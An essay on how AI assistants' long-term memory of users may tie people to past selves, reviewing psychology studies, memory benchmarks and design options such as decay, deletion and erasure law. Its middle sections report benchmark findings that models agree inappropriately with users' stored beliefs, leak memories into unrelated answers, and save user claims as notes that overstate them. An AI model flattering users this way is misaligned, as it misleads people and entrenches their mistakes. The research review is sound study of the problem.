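Describing themselves in a record can also change how people see themselves. In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (2008), Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock asked students to answer questions as if they were either outgoing or shy. Some wrote their answers on a public blog and others in a private document. Afterwards, the students who had written on the blog rated their own personalities closer to the part they had played, while those who had written privately did not.

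This should reassure the teacher, whose evening as an atheist was closer to the private document. It also shows that describing oneself in public can change a person's self-image as well as preserve it, since the bloggers saw themselves differently within a single session. Unlike a document, however, an assistant replies. Joseph Walther and colleagues (2011) later found that the shift was stronger when people received feedback on how they had presented themselves. An assistant that answered the teacher as a fellow sceptic might therefore do more than the typing did to turn a pose into a belief. Both experiments measured how people rated themselves shortly afterwards, so neither shows that the change lasted.

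Other people's expectations can have a similar effect on someone who doesn't know about them. Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid (1977) arranged phone calls between male and female students who had never met. Each man was shown a photo and told it was of the woman he was about to talk to, but the researchers had assigned the photos at random. Judges who heard only the women's side of the calls rated the women as friendlier and more sociable when the man had seen an attractive photo. The men had treated these women more warmly, and the women had responded in kind. Psychologists call this behavioural confirmation.

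The teacher could be in the same position as those women. The line "User is losing his religious faith" might affect how the assistant talks to him, and he might then talk more like someone losing his faith, even if he never read the line. The assistant could also take his new remarks as further evidence that the line was right.

The strength of this effect outside the laboratory is less clear. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson made it famous in 1968 by telling teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make rapid progress. Some of those pupils, mainly the youngest, then gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) reviewed later experiments of this kind and found hardly any effect where teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before hearing the prediction. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) reviewed decades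 of classroom research and concluded that such effects are real but usually small, and may be more likely to fade than to build up. They also thought the effects might be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

The effects of a teacher's expectations probably fade partly because pupils get a new teacher every year, who may expect something different. A person who uses one assistant for everything has no such change. But an assistant that has talked with someone for months has much more to go on than a single label, as did the teachers who already knew their pupils.

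People can also resist other people's expectations of them. William Swann and Robin Ely (1984) had interviewers question people they had mistaken expectations about. People who were sure of their own personalities usually changed the interviewer's mind. They acted as the interviewer expected only when the interviewer was confident and they were unsure of themselves. In April the Sunday school teacher is unsure of what he believes, and assistants often sound confident. If these results carry over to software, an old description influences people more while they are changing their minds than when their minds are made up.

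### Looking back and being reminded

This research gives little support to the claim that people need their records to disappear. The students went back to the gym while their absences were still on file, and people who compared themselves with their past made as much progress as those who looked only at a target. Most archives go unread. As long as the woman has to open her old chats herself, she can read them when she wants to know what is in them and stop when she has seen enough.

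Records that software brings up unasked are riskier. The pedometer users were less happy when their step count was on display, Price could not switch off her memories, and the women on the phone did not know that a photo was affecting the conversation. An assistant can combine these conditions by choosing the moment, repeating itself, and acting on a description that its user has never seen. But banning all unrequested reminders would also do some harm, because people often avoid checking their progress unless someone prompts them. A reminder about a goal that the user has recently confirmed helps them do what they have chosen, while a remark about what sort of person they have been may influence a choice they are still making, so it would make more sense to treat the two differently.

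This narrows Burkell's claim but doesn't refute it. People may need to avoid seeing old descriptions of themselves while they decide who to be, and an assistant could withhold those descriptions without deleting them. So far, almost no research has tested whether merely knowing that a complete record exists burdens people.

Nobody has yet followed users of AI assistants with long-term memory for several years to see whether they change less than other people. Such a study would randomly assign volunteers to an assistant that keeps everything and brings it up freely, one that keeps everything but mentions old matters only on request, or one that deletes its records after three months. If Burkell is right that the past has to fade, people in the deletion group should change more than those in the on-request group. If the problem is being reminded, those two groups should change about equally,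 and only the people whose assistant freely brings up the past should change less. The researchers would record which major commitments people dropped or took up, and ask whether they regarded the result as their own, since a person who keeps a faith after years of doubt has still formed a self.

It would make sense to recruit people already near a turning point, such as students leaving home, new retirees or churchgoers with doubts, because the study could then be smaller. If 10% of an ordinary sample gave up a major commitment during the study, and reminders cut that to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the starting rate were 30%, and reminders cut it by the same proportion, to 24%, they would need fewer than 900 per group. The companies would also have to keep the three versions stable for years, which may be the hardest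 condition to meet.

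## Do the assistant's answers tie users to their stored profile?

A stored profile could influence a user the way the photo influenced the women in Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid's telephone experiment, but only if it changes the assistant's answers. Computer scientists spent much of 2026 testing whether it does. They now have a great deal of evidence about the answers but very little about how those answers affect users.

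### How a profile can feed itself

Suppose that in April, the Sunday school teacher asks for ideas for the Easter weekend, and his profile still includes the line "User is losing his religious faith." Because of that line, the assistant suggests a walk in the hills and doesn't mention church. He tells the assistant he enjoyed the walk, and the software records that he likes to spend religious holidays outdoors. When he asks about Christmas, the model has two lines that make it less likely to suggest church. Each answer was reasonable given the profile, but the software treats the second line as new evidence about him, even though it exists partly because of the first.

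In this loop, the profile changes the answer, the answer changes what the user does or says, and the software uses that reaction to write the next profile. The loop breaks if the model doesn't use the old line in the profile, if the teacher goes to church anyway and mentions it, or if the software then corrects what it has stored.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, express the step from profile to answer in simple notation:

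*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*]

*y* ~ *f*(· | *p*)

*M* is the list of stored memories, *q* is the user's question, and the double bar joins them into a single text, *p*. The model *f* receives only *p* and draws its answer *y* from the answers that *p* makes likely. A change in *M* can therefore change *y* even if the user asks the same question.

Let *M* contain three lines about the teacher: he teaches Sunday school, he is losing his religious faith, and he is allergic to nuts. If *q* is "Do people who go to church live longer?", a good answer would describe the research in the same way to a believer and an atheist. Playing down the research to suit his supposed loss of faith would be memory-induced sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stored beliefs or self-image when the question calls for a neutral answer. If he asks for help with a speech for his sister's wedding and the draft includes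 a joke about outgrowing religion, that is cross-domain leakage, in which a stored fact about one part of a user's life affects an answer about another part where it is irrelevant. But if he asks what to bake for the Sunday school picnic, the model should take his nut allergy into account.

### 500 cases chosen to cause trouble

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 such cases, each pairing one question with 4 to 16 memories. They used 200 to test for leakage, 200 for sycophancy, and 100 to check that a model would use a memory it needed. They ran the cases on 18 models and had another model score the answers. The median failure rate was 53% on the leakage cases and 97% on the sycophancy cases.

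These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often models fail in everyday use. One model proposed memories and questions, a second scored three test models' answers, and a search program kept producing variations on the cases that had gone worst. The researchers then tried the top cases on models not used in the search. They also gave each model three attempts at every leakage and sycophancy case and counted the case as failed if any attempt went wrong. Under this rule, a model that answered badly half the time, independently on each attempt, would fail 87.5% of cases. Human reviewers confirmed that the cases were realistic, but that doesn't show how often such cases come up.

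Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the headline figures. When the researchers randomly shuffled the memories among the cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous rate, so the particular memories caused most of it. Switching memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially. Leakage ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3. GPT-5.2 also had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 59%. Questions that invited the model to confirm users' ideas of who they are had the highest average failure rate, 94.9%, though the rate for questions about ordinary beliefs was nearly as high, at 92.4%.

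Models that used memory well differed in how often they misused it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the cases where it needed a memory and 18% of the leakage cases, while Gemini 3 Pro failed 4% and 60%, respectively. So using memory well does not require a high leakage rate, though Claude Opus 4.5 still failed 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

### Do the answers become more alike?

PersistBench scores answers to single questions, whereas Cohen's worry about modulation is that answers become less varied overall. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It uses 1,700 test questions based on the long conversations of 20 people to compare six models with and without several kinds of memory. Overall scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory.

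About half of the questions test for repetition. The model answers several different questions about one of the user's interests, and software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then calculate

*S* = 1 − *s*

where *s* is the average similarity between pairs of answers. A high *S* means that the answers are varied. GPT-4o-mini scored 72 out of 100 without memory and between 54 and 63 with it, depending on the memory system. Hu and colleagues also found that the models they examined gave the memories more than twice as much weight as the question itself, after allowing for length.

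This fits Cohen's prediction, but the measure can't separate narrowing from ordinary helpfulness. A photographer who asks about landscapes, portraits and night skies should get answers that take the same camera into account. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier. A fairer test of Cohen's claim would count how often an assistant suggested something outside a user's recorded interests and check whether this became rarer as the profile grew.

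### A summary can agree more than the chats it came from

The profiles in these benchmarks are artificial, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked the researchers' chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

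Without any context, the models gave agreeable answers between 30% and 73% of the time. Adding a memory profile that software had distilled from a student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the chats themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more agreeable with the chats, but not with the profiles. It also became 15 points more agreeable after conversations unrelated to any user, so for some models part of the effect comes from the length of the context.

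Jain and colleagues also had students rate how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Giving the model a student's chats made no significant difference on average. The explanations moved towards the student's views, by up to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model had inferred those views accurately. If a model infers them wrongly, its explanation might lean towards views the student doesn't hold, and this measure would miss that. The assistant would be making this mistake about the teacher in April if it still classed him as an unbeliever.

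CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a test with the same 38 students, so it doesn't count as separate evidence. According to the article, nobody had directly tested how memory affects the news that assistants present.

One reason a short profile has more influence than the conversations behind it could be that Jain and colleagues accompanied the profile with an instruction to personalise. But in *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap and traced much of it to the summarising. Their benchmark, MIST, consists of artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science or medicine, or defends a rule that would justify doing wrong, and an assistant replies. A model then answers a multiple-choice question.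 The researchers took the questions the model had answered correctly without any conversation and measured how often it now switched to the answer the user's mistake would suggest.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it received the whole conversation, and between 18% and 41% of the time when it received only what a commercial memory system had extracted, depending on the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with the system that had the strongest effect. On science questions, GPT-5.2's rate rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. The teacher's questions about how to live are closer to the moral ones, but they have no agreed answer, whereas Bensal and colleagues chose dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees.

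The memory systems tended to keep what the user had said and lose what the assistant had said in reply. With Mem0, later answers barely changed if the assistant had argued against the user's moral rule. But if the user admitted the mistake, the rate of switching dropped from 42.1% to 6.9%. The models followed the stored view whether it was right or wrong. Across the systems, a correct stored view turned most of a model's wrong moral answers into right ones.

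These findings make the distinction between an archive and a profile more important. The full record of the evening when the teacher argued for atheism includes his reasons for doing it and the assistant's objections, while a profile that records only that he rejects religion omits both. An assistant that reread the old chats before answering might therefore tie him to what he said in February less than one that kept only its own conclusion, even though it would have far more information about him.

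### A matched profile in fourteen models

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates the effect of knowing the user from the effect of extra text. Agreeing with someone is often correct, so the researchers first labelled the claims in 3,298 test messages by whether they deserved a challenge. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorsed a claim that needed correcting or failed to question it. The messages came from artificial characters, and the researchers could put either the right character's profile or someone else's before each message.

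Giving models the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on a match between the profile and what the user is saying, which the loop requires.

The effect was weaker when about 24,000 words of conversation came between the profile and the question. It fell to 3.9 points when that conversation was about maths and science, and to 1.8 points when it involved the same character, perhaps because the conversation already contained much of the information in the profile. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, assistants usually receive their memories at the start of a conversation, so a profile's influence may be strongest in a new chat and fade as the chat goes on.

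An average increase of seven points is modest. If the teacher asked three questions a week about his faith for six months, all as leading as the test messages, he would get about five more answers out of 78 that agreed with him when they shouldn't. How he asked would matter more, since even with no profile the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from characters who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from those who seemed open to it. A man who asks for the best case against his own view is already protecting himself from much of this. The researchers caution that their artificial characters and messages can't show how often real assistants behave this way.

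### What the assistant writes down next

A profile can reinforce itself only if the software turns a conversation into a new note and then relies on that note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models on two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A simulated user made a claim in a first chat. The researchers then wiped that conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so only notes the agent had chosen to write could preserve the claim.

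In one case the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right, and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent noted this preference. In the next chat the user asked for a guide to help a client declutter, and the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it in a note, and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents decided what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were already more inclined to accept. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its reliance on them fell to the level of runs without a note, which suggests that saving a claim made later answers more likely to rely on it. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim more authoritatively than the user had.

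The newest models failed far less often. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs on Hermes-Agent and 53% on OpenClaw, while its successor, GPT-6-Sol, failed in 15% and 13% and saved fewer of the claims. The latest DeepSeek model in the test improved on its predecessor by a similar amount. The loop persists in these newer models, since a saved note still more than doubled their failure rate. Results from models released a year ago probably overstate how strongly current assistants rely on a user's past claims.

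### When the user has changed

A profile can be accurate when the software writes it and wrong six months later. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. At some point a life event changes what the user wants, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive and then wants direct advice. The model later has to choose the reply that suits her new preference from five options, one of which fits her old one.

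The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly only 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences were consistent across all 25 models, but neither is large. The models had almost as much trouble with unchanged preferences, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

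Li and colleagues ran a smaller but more telling test with newer models. They took 200 questions about changed preferences and removed all the irrelevant conversations, so the models no longer had to search for the evidence. GPT-6 Astra still chose correctly only 27% of the time, and a version of Gemini 4 did so 58% of the time. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Without that sentence, the models often failed to infer from the evidence that the user now wanted something else. Three people were also tested on a sample of the questions, knowing the earlier preference and reading only the conversation about the event. At least two of the three picked the intended new preference on 87% of the questions, though their task was easier.

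Assuming that people haven't changed is often sensible. To make their simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked about six related preferences before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the events led to a large shift in at least two of the six. An assistant that predicted no such shift would have been right more than four times in five. But its mistakes would fall on the people who were changing, for whom self-formation is most active.

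Similar difficulties arise when users change how they want an agent to behave. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four models and found that they did not reliably adapt as users' wishes changed. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked agents that serve one person over many sessions. The share of failures involving the links between facts about the user and ways of doing a task rose from 59.8% in early sessions to 72.9% in later ones, which suggests that keeping a profile consistent gets harder as it grows.

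The retractions in MIST and the added sentence in HorizonBench both suggest that users can do a lot by telling the assistant they have changed, but they can write that only once they know what has changed. The teacher could write it easily a few years later, as a contented Quaker. In April, though, he has started praying again without knowing whether it will last, and the most he could honestly write is that he no longer knows what he believes. None of these tests included a user who said that. It would be worth finding out whether a model would then give less weight to the old line or treat his uncertainty as another sign that he is losing his faith.

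### From answers to people

All these benchmarks score what a model writes. None of them shows that users change less because of it. The teacher may ignore a suggestion, argue with it, or become more curious about the other side after reading a one-sided answer.

Users may also like being agreed with. CJR describes a study in the journal *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the same model again. It also quotes Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, who warn of "a feedback loop where users become increasingly confident in their misconceptions". If users reward agreement, their reactions won't correct the profile. But being tied to a past self would involve more than growing confident in mistaken beliefs, since people can also hold on to true ones.

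Researchers could test the whole loop by randomly withholding individual lines of a profile instead of switching memory off. In Dash and colleagues' study, donors who had any saved memories had about 30 each. With users' consent, an assistant could use a random half of each person's lines and ignore the rest. After six months, the users would mark which lines were no longer true of them. If profiles keep people from changing, the ignored lines should go out of date more often. If 20% of the ignored lines and 17% of the lines in use went out of date, detecting the difference would take about 5,200 lines, which fewer than 200 people could supply. The researchers would have to stop the software from relearning the ignored lines, and they would need more people if they counted only lines about beliefs and aims.

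The closest thing to evidence about users comes from a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, which also measured how people responded to advice. In a test of over-reliance, memory did not make people accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions, though they may have accepted slightly more of its plausible ones. They became more willing to follow advice over the week, but no faster than people whose AI kept no memory from one day to the next. The two groups also ended the week about equally confident in their ability to cope. These results are evidence against a strong, immediate influence on users. However, the researchers did not ask whether anyone had revised a belief or commitment, and few participants can have changed enough in five days for their profiles to be out of date.

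## What forgetting and other design choices can do

Most tests of memory compare an assistant that has a profile of its user with one that has none. Companies have many options in between, because they can separately limit what an assistant records, how long it keeps that information, what it infers from it and how it reuses it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already let users make some of these choices.

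Dorri and Zwick propose six principles for reducing a company's advantage in memory:

1. Organise memory around the user's goals rather than the company's.
2. Show people what the assistant remembers, explain why it is using a particular memory, and let them dispute it.
3. Build in forgetting, and make old data harder to use.
4. Support people's own memory and judgement instead of replacing them.
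5. Keep what the assistant learns in one part of a person's life out of the others.
6. Have regulators and industry bodies limit retention, enforce rights to move and erase data, and audit companies.

These principles are untested, like the rest of the theory. Most difficulties appear only when a company has to turn an aim like "build in forgetting" into a rule that software can follow.

### Recording less

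Temporary chats are the simplest way to give people unobserved space. In February the Sunday school teacher could use one to ask for the best case for atheism, and the assistant would add nothing about his faith to his profile. The companies still keep the text for a while. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may still see some of them for safety reasons, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

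A chat that adds nothing to the profile may still use it. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat can use everything ChatGPT already remembers unless the user turns personalisation off before the first message. If the teacher forgets, an old line about his faith may influence the answer. Claude's incognito chats don't use stored memories, though Claude can still see preferences the user has written into their settings.

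Temporary chats also lose continuity. The teacher would have to explain himself again in April, and the woman who asks about divinity schools would have no record of her six springs. And people have to know in advance which conversations they may want to disown, but a doubt can arise halfway through planning a lesson.

A default can make this decision for the user. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not add health, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity to its memory unless the user allows it. This rule should keep "User is losing his religious faith" out of the profile without the teacher doing anything. It is less convenient for people who want the assistant to remember such things. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which a user would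 have to mention whenever they asked for recipes if Claude didn't remember it.

The default covers only Claude's memory. The teacher's chats stay in his history, and he can have Claude search them if he has a paid subscription. A list of sensitive subjects also misses much of what people are trying to figure out. Anthropic's examples don't include work, but someone thinking of leaving a career may want the assistant to forget that they are considering it just as much.

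Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that acts before the assistant receives a question. It predicts what ChatGPT would note down about the user, warns them if the note would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The models behind the tool took less than half a second to predict a note.

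The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. Two of them judged the new wording less personal in at least 95% of cases and thought the answers remained useful in 87% to 91%, depending on the version of the tool. But they did not test whether ChatGPT stopped saving notes. It might still save them, since it had already turned one donor's impersonal question about Schopenhauer into a note about that donor's interests. The teacher's request for the best case for atheism is also impersonal, so it might be saved in the same way. If he asked only impersonal questions, the assistant couldn't help him with his own situation.

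### Expiry and decay

People who think we need to be forgotten want records to lapse without anyone having to delete them. Google automatically deletes Gemini chats after 18 months, unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. Ordinary ChatGPT chats have no such limit, though a workplace can set one, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. An 18-month limit would keep the teacher from coming across his February chats ten years later. But it would leave the woman with chats from at most two of her six springs, unless she thought to change the setting before the early chats were deleted.

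A more flexible rule deletes only what is no longer used. Some organisations that use Claude set a retention period for chats, and Anthropic also deletes memory entries that haven't been updated within that period. This would remove a plan that an employee had dropped but keep one they still mention.

Decay is more gradual. A stored item counts for less as it ages, unless the user renews it. In a simple version, each statement loses half its weight over a fixed period called the half-life:

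*w* = 2^(−*a*/*h*)

Here *w* is the statement's weight, *a* is its age in days and *h* is the half-life. In an invented example, the woman told her assistant 40 times, about 200 days ago, that she wanted to become a department head. About ten days ago she told it five times that she wanted to go to divinity school instead. She also mentioned a penicillin allergy once, 200 days ago. The assistant adds up the weights to get a score for each:

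| Half-life | Department head | Divinity school | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| 90 days | 8.6 | 4.6 | 0.21 |
| 30 days | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.01 |

Without decay, the old ambition easily outweighs the new one. It still does with a half-life of 90 days, even though she hasn't mentioned it for more than six months. With a half-life of 30 days, the new ambition weighs much more. The two would tie at about 63 days, so the half-life a company chooses could determine which ambition the assistant gives more weight.

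Waiting would not help her. Under the 90-day rule, both scores shrink at the same rate, so the old ambition stays almost twice as strong until she says something more. She would have had to mention divinity school ten times rather than five for it to score higher. Such a rule would work badly for people who change their minds quietly.

The 30-day rule that lets her change direction also cuts the weight given to her allergy to a hundredth of what it was. She has no reason to mention the allergy again, because it hasn't changed. Decay needs exceptions for facts like this. If the company chooses them, it decides which facts about her never fade. Otherwise she has to review her profile regularly and guess what will matter later.

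Forgetting can also be automatic. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source AI companions, assistants and components. One component, Ombre Brain, lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, and moves the faded ones to an archive. An allergy might be kept because it is important, but the teacher's worst night in February might also be kept because it was intense. Feng and colleagues warn that people may be left with moments they would rather forget. The exception for frequent recall could cause more trouble. If the software's own use of a memory counts as recall, a line in the profile that the assistant keeps using will never fade, even if the user never repeats it, so decay would not stop the profile from reinforcing itself.

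An assistant called GAIA sorts memories by type. It keeps durable facts, such as an allergy, and lets temporary states, such as a head cold, expire. This works well for such clear cases. But in March a model would have had to guess which type the teacher's loss of faith was, and the teacher himself didn't know.

### Deletion and local storage

Deletion lets users decide what should go, which suits those who put control first, but they may have to delete the same fact in several places. According to OpenAI, a user who wants to remove something from ChatGPT completely has to check the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat may leave a memory that came from it. Switching off ChatGPT's memory leaves the chats in place, and the software may draw new memories from them if the user switches memory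 back on. If the teacher deleted the line about his faith but kept his February chats, the software could write something similar again.

Deletion can also leave traces. Ellis, who had two cats, told Gemini to remove that fact. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it kept a record that Ellis had changed something about cats. This informal test covered only one harmless fact. If the same thing happened to the teacher, the assistant would delete his doubts but keep a record that he had removed something about religion.

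Deleting an entry may also leave behind later entries that grew out of it. If the teacher deleted the line about his faith, the note about spending religious holidays outdoors would remain. To remove both, the software would have to keep additional records of which memories influenced which answers.

Feng and colleagues found that personal AI systems often "forget" information by hiding it. An assistant called Leon marks records as deleted but removes them permanently only after a retention period. GAIA and a companion called pulse keep outdated facts alongside current ones. For Burkell, hiding old facts might be enough if they never came up again. Hiding them would not help someone troubled by the mere existence of the record.

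Not everyone has the same controls. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that Google launched the feature in November 2026 officially only for adults in the United States with a paid AI plan, although it also worked on a free account outside the country.

If the user's own device stored the memory but the model still ran on the company's servers, the company would still receive part of the record, because the device would have to send relevant memories with each question. Keeping the whole record from the company would require running the model on the device too, and models that can do so are usually less capable. The user would also have to make backups, or losing a laptop could mean losing six years of questions.

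Some people might still feel observed by an AI that stores their data locally. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One did not want her companion to see her through a camera, even if the whole system ran locally, because she wanted to look her best in front of it. "It's not just a privacy issue," she said. She considered the companion her partner, so people who use an assistant for work may not feel the same. But her reaction fits Calo's view that a humanlike interface can inhibit people regardless of what happens to their data.

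### Memory without unapproved conclusions

A company could let its assistant store what people say but not what the software concludes about them. GAIA instructs its model to treat users' statements as evidence and to disregard the assistant's own claims, so that its guesses aren't later taken as facts. A companion called Miru, by contrast, stores impressions its model forms during conversations. GAIA's approach would address Hildebrandt's worry about software that settles on one reading of a person, and it would make the profile more like Otto's notebook. But it would not protect the teacher from what he said on the evening he argued for atheism, which the assistant would still store.

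Asking him to approve each memory would give him a chance to correct that. Dorri and Zwick suggest that an assistant could ask, "Should I keep this interaction to personalize future suggestions?" Dash and colleagues found one memory for every 11 messages. At that rate, someone who sent 90 messages in two weeks would get about eight requests. Many people would probably start accepting them without reading them.

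A request for approval can also press the user to answer a question they would rather leave open. If the assistant asked the teacher in March whether it should remember that he was losing his faith, he would have to confirm or deny something he had not yet decided. Pressly might object to this even more than to a line the teacher never saw. In the career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed, repeated requests to decide were associated with more doubt. A better request would offer to remember that he had been reading arguments for and against belief.

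The ban on stored conclusions doesn't stop a model from guessing again. Given that he teaches Sunday school and has asked for the best case for atheism, it can infer his doubts each time it answers. But if the software discards each guess, later answers can't build on it. An assistant could also analyse a person's history only on request. The woman could ask why she returns to the ministry every spring, read the answer, and decide whether to keep it. She would miss patterns she never thought to ask about, which defenders of a full record would consider a real loss.

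### Controlling when memories come up

Keeping an AI's memories of different parts of a person's life separate would put Cohen's semantic discontinuity into practice. A ChatGPT project with project-only memory can't draw on chats outside it, and those chats can't draw on the project. By default, Claude uses the user's general memory inside a project and can use what it learned there in other chats, but the user can change this in settings.

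If the teacher kept his religious questions in a closed compartment, they wouldn't affect a speech for his sister's wedding. But the same separation would stop the assistant from connecting the woman's trouble with her manager to her interest in the ministry, a connection she might have found useful. People also have to decide where a conversation belongs before they know where it will lead. The company can still read every compartment, so compartments protect people more from information leaking between parts of their lives than from the company's power.

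Visible sources help users notice when an old memory has influenced an answer. ChatGPT users can sometimes mark a source as irrelevant, and Claude links to past chats it has searched. If the woman asked about her manager and the answer cited a chat about divinity schools, she could reject the connection. However, ChatGPT's list may be incomplete, and a list of sources is unlikely to alert the teacher that the assistant left a church retreat out of its suggestions. Citing sources can also conflict with forgetting. An answer about Christmas that cites a chat from February gives the teacher the kind of reminder that Burkell thinks people often need to avoid.

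ChatGPT has an option labelled "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI, it reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the chat, file or email it came from. This comes close to what people need if their problem is being reminded. The woman could hear less about an abandoned ambition and still look it up later. But some reminders may still appear, and she can't easily check whether the information affects answers that don't mention it. The option also doesn't limit the company's power over the record.

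Whether such a rule works depends partly on what enforces it. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA's model is instructed not to repeat offers the user has declined, so the rule holds only if the model follows it. The assistant Sentient uses code to hold back notifications during quiet hours, regardless of the model's output. Miru writes people's responses to its messages into its record of the relationship, so a request to be left alone may just become another entry in that record.

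Instructions are a particularly weak way to keep a model from raising an old belief, because telling it not to bring up the teacher's loss of faith means mentioning that loss in the model's input. It would be safer for code to remove the line about it before the model receives anything. But removing too much would block useful reminders about current goals. For high-risk uses of old data, Dorri and Zwick suggest that the software ask for fresh consent or justify the use.

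An assistant can also change how it presents the past. Dorri and Zwick contrast "We recommend X because you always choose X" with a reminder that someone disliked a product at first but later bought it twice more. The reminder shows that the person's preferences have changed before and leaves the next choice open. Similarly, an assistant could tell the teacher that he doubted in February and prayed in April, without judging which was the real him.

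### What the right to erasure covers

European data protection law lets people have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. This could apply to Gemini's Memory feature, because Google names consent as its legal basis for the feature. There are exceptions, including for data needed for a legal claim.

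The right applies most easily to chats, summaries and saved notes, which a company can find in its databases. Inferences about an identifiable person can also be personal data. Loomba and Leong point out that the same European law requires personal data to be accurate and lets people correct it. That would help the teacher if a line was out of date. California's privacy law covers inferences too, but its right to delete applies to information that a business collected from the consumer, so a company could argue that the right doesn't cover an inference it produced itself.

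Ordinary deletion does not cover every copy of a chat. When human reviewers have read a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days does not cover those it has already de-identified. The assistant could hardly use such copies to tailor its answers to the teacher, but a detailed chat may still reveal who wrote it.

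Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for its deletion or privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order covered temporary chats but exempted chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI says that its duty to keep new data this way ended on 26 September 2025, but that it still holds some chats from April to September of that year.

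*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that once training has spread an experience across a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, it is much harder to trace or delete than a record in an external store. OpenAI may use personal chats and memories for training if the user leaves that setting on. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

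The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain the model without it, which takes a great deal of computation. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion request required retraining only one model. Other methods adjust the finished model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed them.

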